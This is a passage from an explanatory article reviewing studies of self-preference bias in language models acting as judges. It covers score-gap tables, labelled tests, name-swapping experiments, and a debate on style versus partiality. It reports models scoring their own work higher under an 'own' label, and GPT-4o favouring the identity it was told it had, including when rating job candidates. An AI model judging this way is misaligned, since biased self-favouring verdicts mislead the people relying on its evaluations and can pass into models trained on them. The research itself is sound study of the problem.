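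|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

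Without labels, three judges (Kimi, GPT-5.5 and Claude) scored their own selections significantly higher than the other selections, and two (Grok and the smaller Qwen) scored theirs significantly lower. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. Quality is a good explanation for some of the gaps, such as Kimi's.

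The average self-preference is less clear. Every model judged itself and the other nine, so differences in quality and severity cancel out in the average gap, which stays at 0.18 points after the adjustment. The adjustment removes the gap only when the two judges that gave nearly everything the same score are excluded. For the other eight, the gap before adjustment is 0.23 points. In the analysis that let each of the ten judges have its own degree of self-preference, the 95% interval for the average was −0.08 to 0.44, which is compatible both with no self-preference and with self-preference as large as the effect of the labels.

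For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues chose 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored about the same. The judge then scored every selection under both labels. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the judge had made them and 4.91 when another model had. Under the "other" label, the same selections averaged 4.50 and 4.48. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six both raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label.

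The true source made no difference here, but that isn't evidence against self-preference in the unlabelled test. If a judge had overrated one of its own selections, the matching would have paired it with a better selection that the judge scored the same.

The unlabelled gaps also poorly predict how judges react to labels. Across the ten judges, the correlation between the gap and the difference the labels made is about −0.14. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged its own work most harshly without labels and responded most to labels when they were added.

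Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test with 90 research proposals, after another model had evened out their style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Judges may associate their own work with particular strengths and weaknesses rather than rating it higher on every criterion.

### Labels that name a model

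Telling a judge which model wrote a text adds the model's reputation as a possible cause of its choice. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a blog post on ten topics and then choose the best of the three posts on each topic. Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes without labels, 11.3% with correct labels, and 51.4% when they carried Claude's name. A judge that favoured posts carrying its own name would have shown the opposite pattern. Claude gave its own posts 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's, which could be due to self-preference, the reputation of the name "Claude", or both. Chae and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by not naming any models.

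Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the source names. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries fell from 0.73 with correct names to 0.32 with the names reversed. For CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, so the text could affect the preference more than the name did.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, varied the identity given to the judge. They asked GPT-4o to match model names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Through OpenAI's API, with nothing said about its identity, it favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" 52.7% of the time, no different from chance. It did so 94.3% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% when told it was Gemini. The assigned identity also affected practical judgments. GPT-4o rated a job candidate who had praised GPT above one who had praised Gemini (5.17 against 4.98 out of 7), and the order reversed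 when it was told it was Gemini.

This shows that a model can favour whatever it identifies as, but in these experiments it was judging names and associations, not its own writing. Many self-preference tests use the same kind of interface without stating the judge's identity. A gap in those tests is unlikely to come from a preference for a name, and a label effect can explain it only if the judge has inferred who wrote the text.

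### When quality is a matter of taste

Suppose the gap is caused by style. For example, a judge writes with many careful qualifications and favours any text that does the same. Whether this is bias depends on what "better" means for a text that has no correct answer.

One explanation is that the judge is applying its taste. Lehr and colleagues note that a model may write in a style because it considers that style good, as a person might imitate an admired author. The model then prefers the style rather than itself. Every judge of essays needs some standard, and it would be odd to require writers to reject the standard they write by when they judge. Mahbub and Feng similarly point out that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating the judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. They think a better aim is to stop judges relying too heavily on those beliefs.

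The opposing view is that a model standing in for human readers should reward what they value, so its preferences are in error to the extent that they differ from readers' preferences. Wataoka and colleagues take this view and warn that using GPT-4 as a judge could promote its style and policies. A rival model that loses because it writes plainly is no better off if the judge would penalize plain writing from any other source. If developers also train new models on the judge's verdicts, those models can pick up a preference that few readers share.

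But readers disagree. The Chatbot Arena voter rejected GPT-4's list of blue items, though another reader might have found its opening explanation useful. Treating one vote, or even the majority's vote, as the truth means counting every minority preference as an error.

The second position is stronger for leaderboards presented as showing what users prefer. On these, a judge's taste is a bias if it differs from the users' and benefits the judge's own outputs, even if the judge applies it consistently. The first is stronger when someone has chosen a judge for its taste, as a magazine might choose an editor. Neither position justifies a judge's preference for its own wrong answer to a factual question, because correctness isn't a matter of taste.

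Researchers could also separate a preference for a style from partiality by having another model rewrite rivals' essays in the judge's style and having readers check that the essays were still equally good. If the judge favours its own essays only for their style, it should favour the imitations just as much. If it still prefers its own, style alone does not explain the preference.
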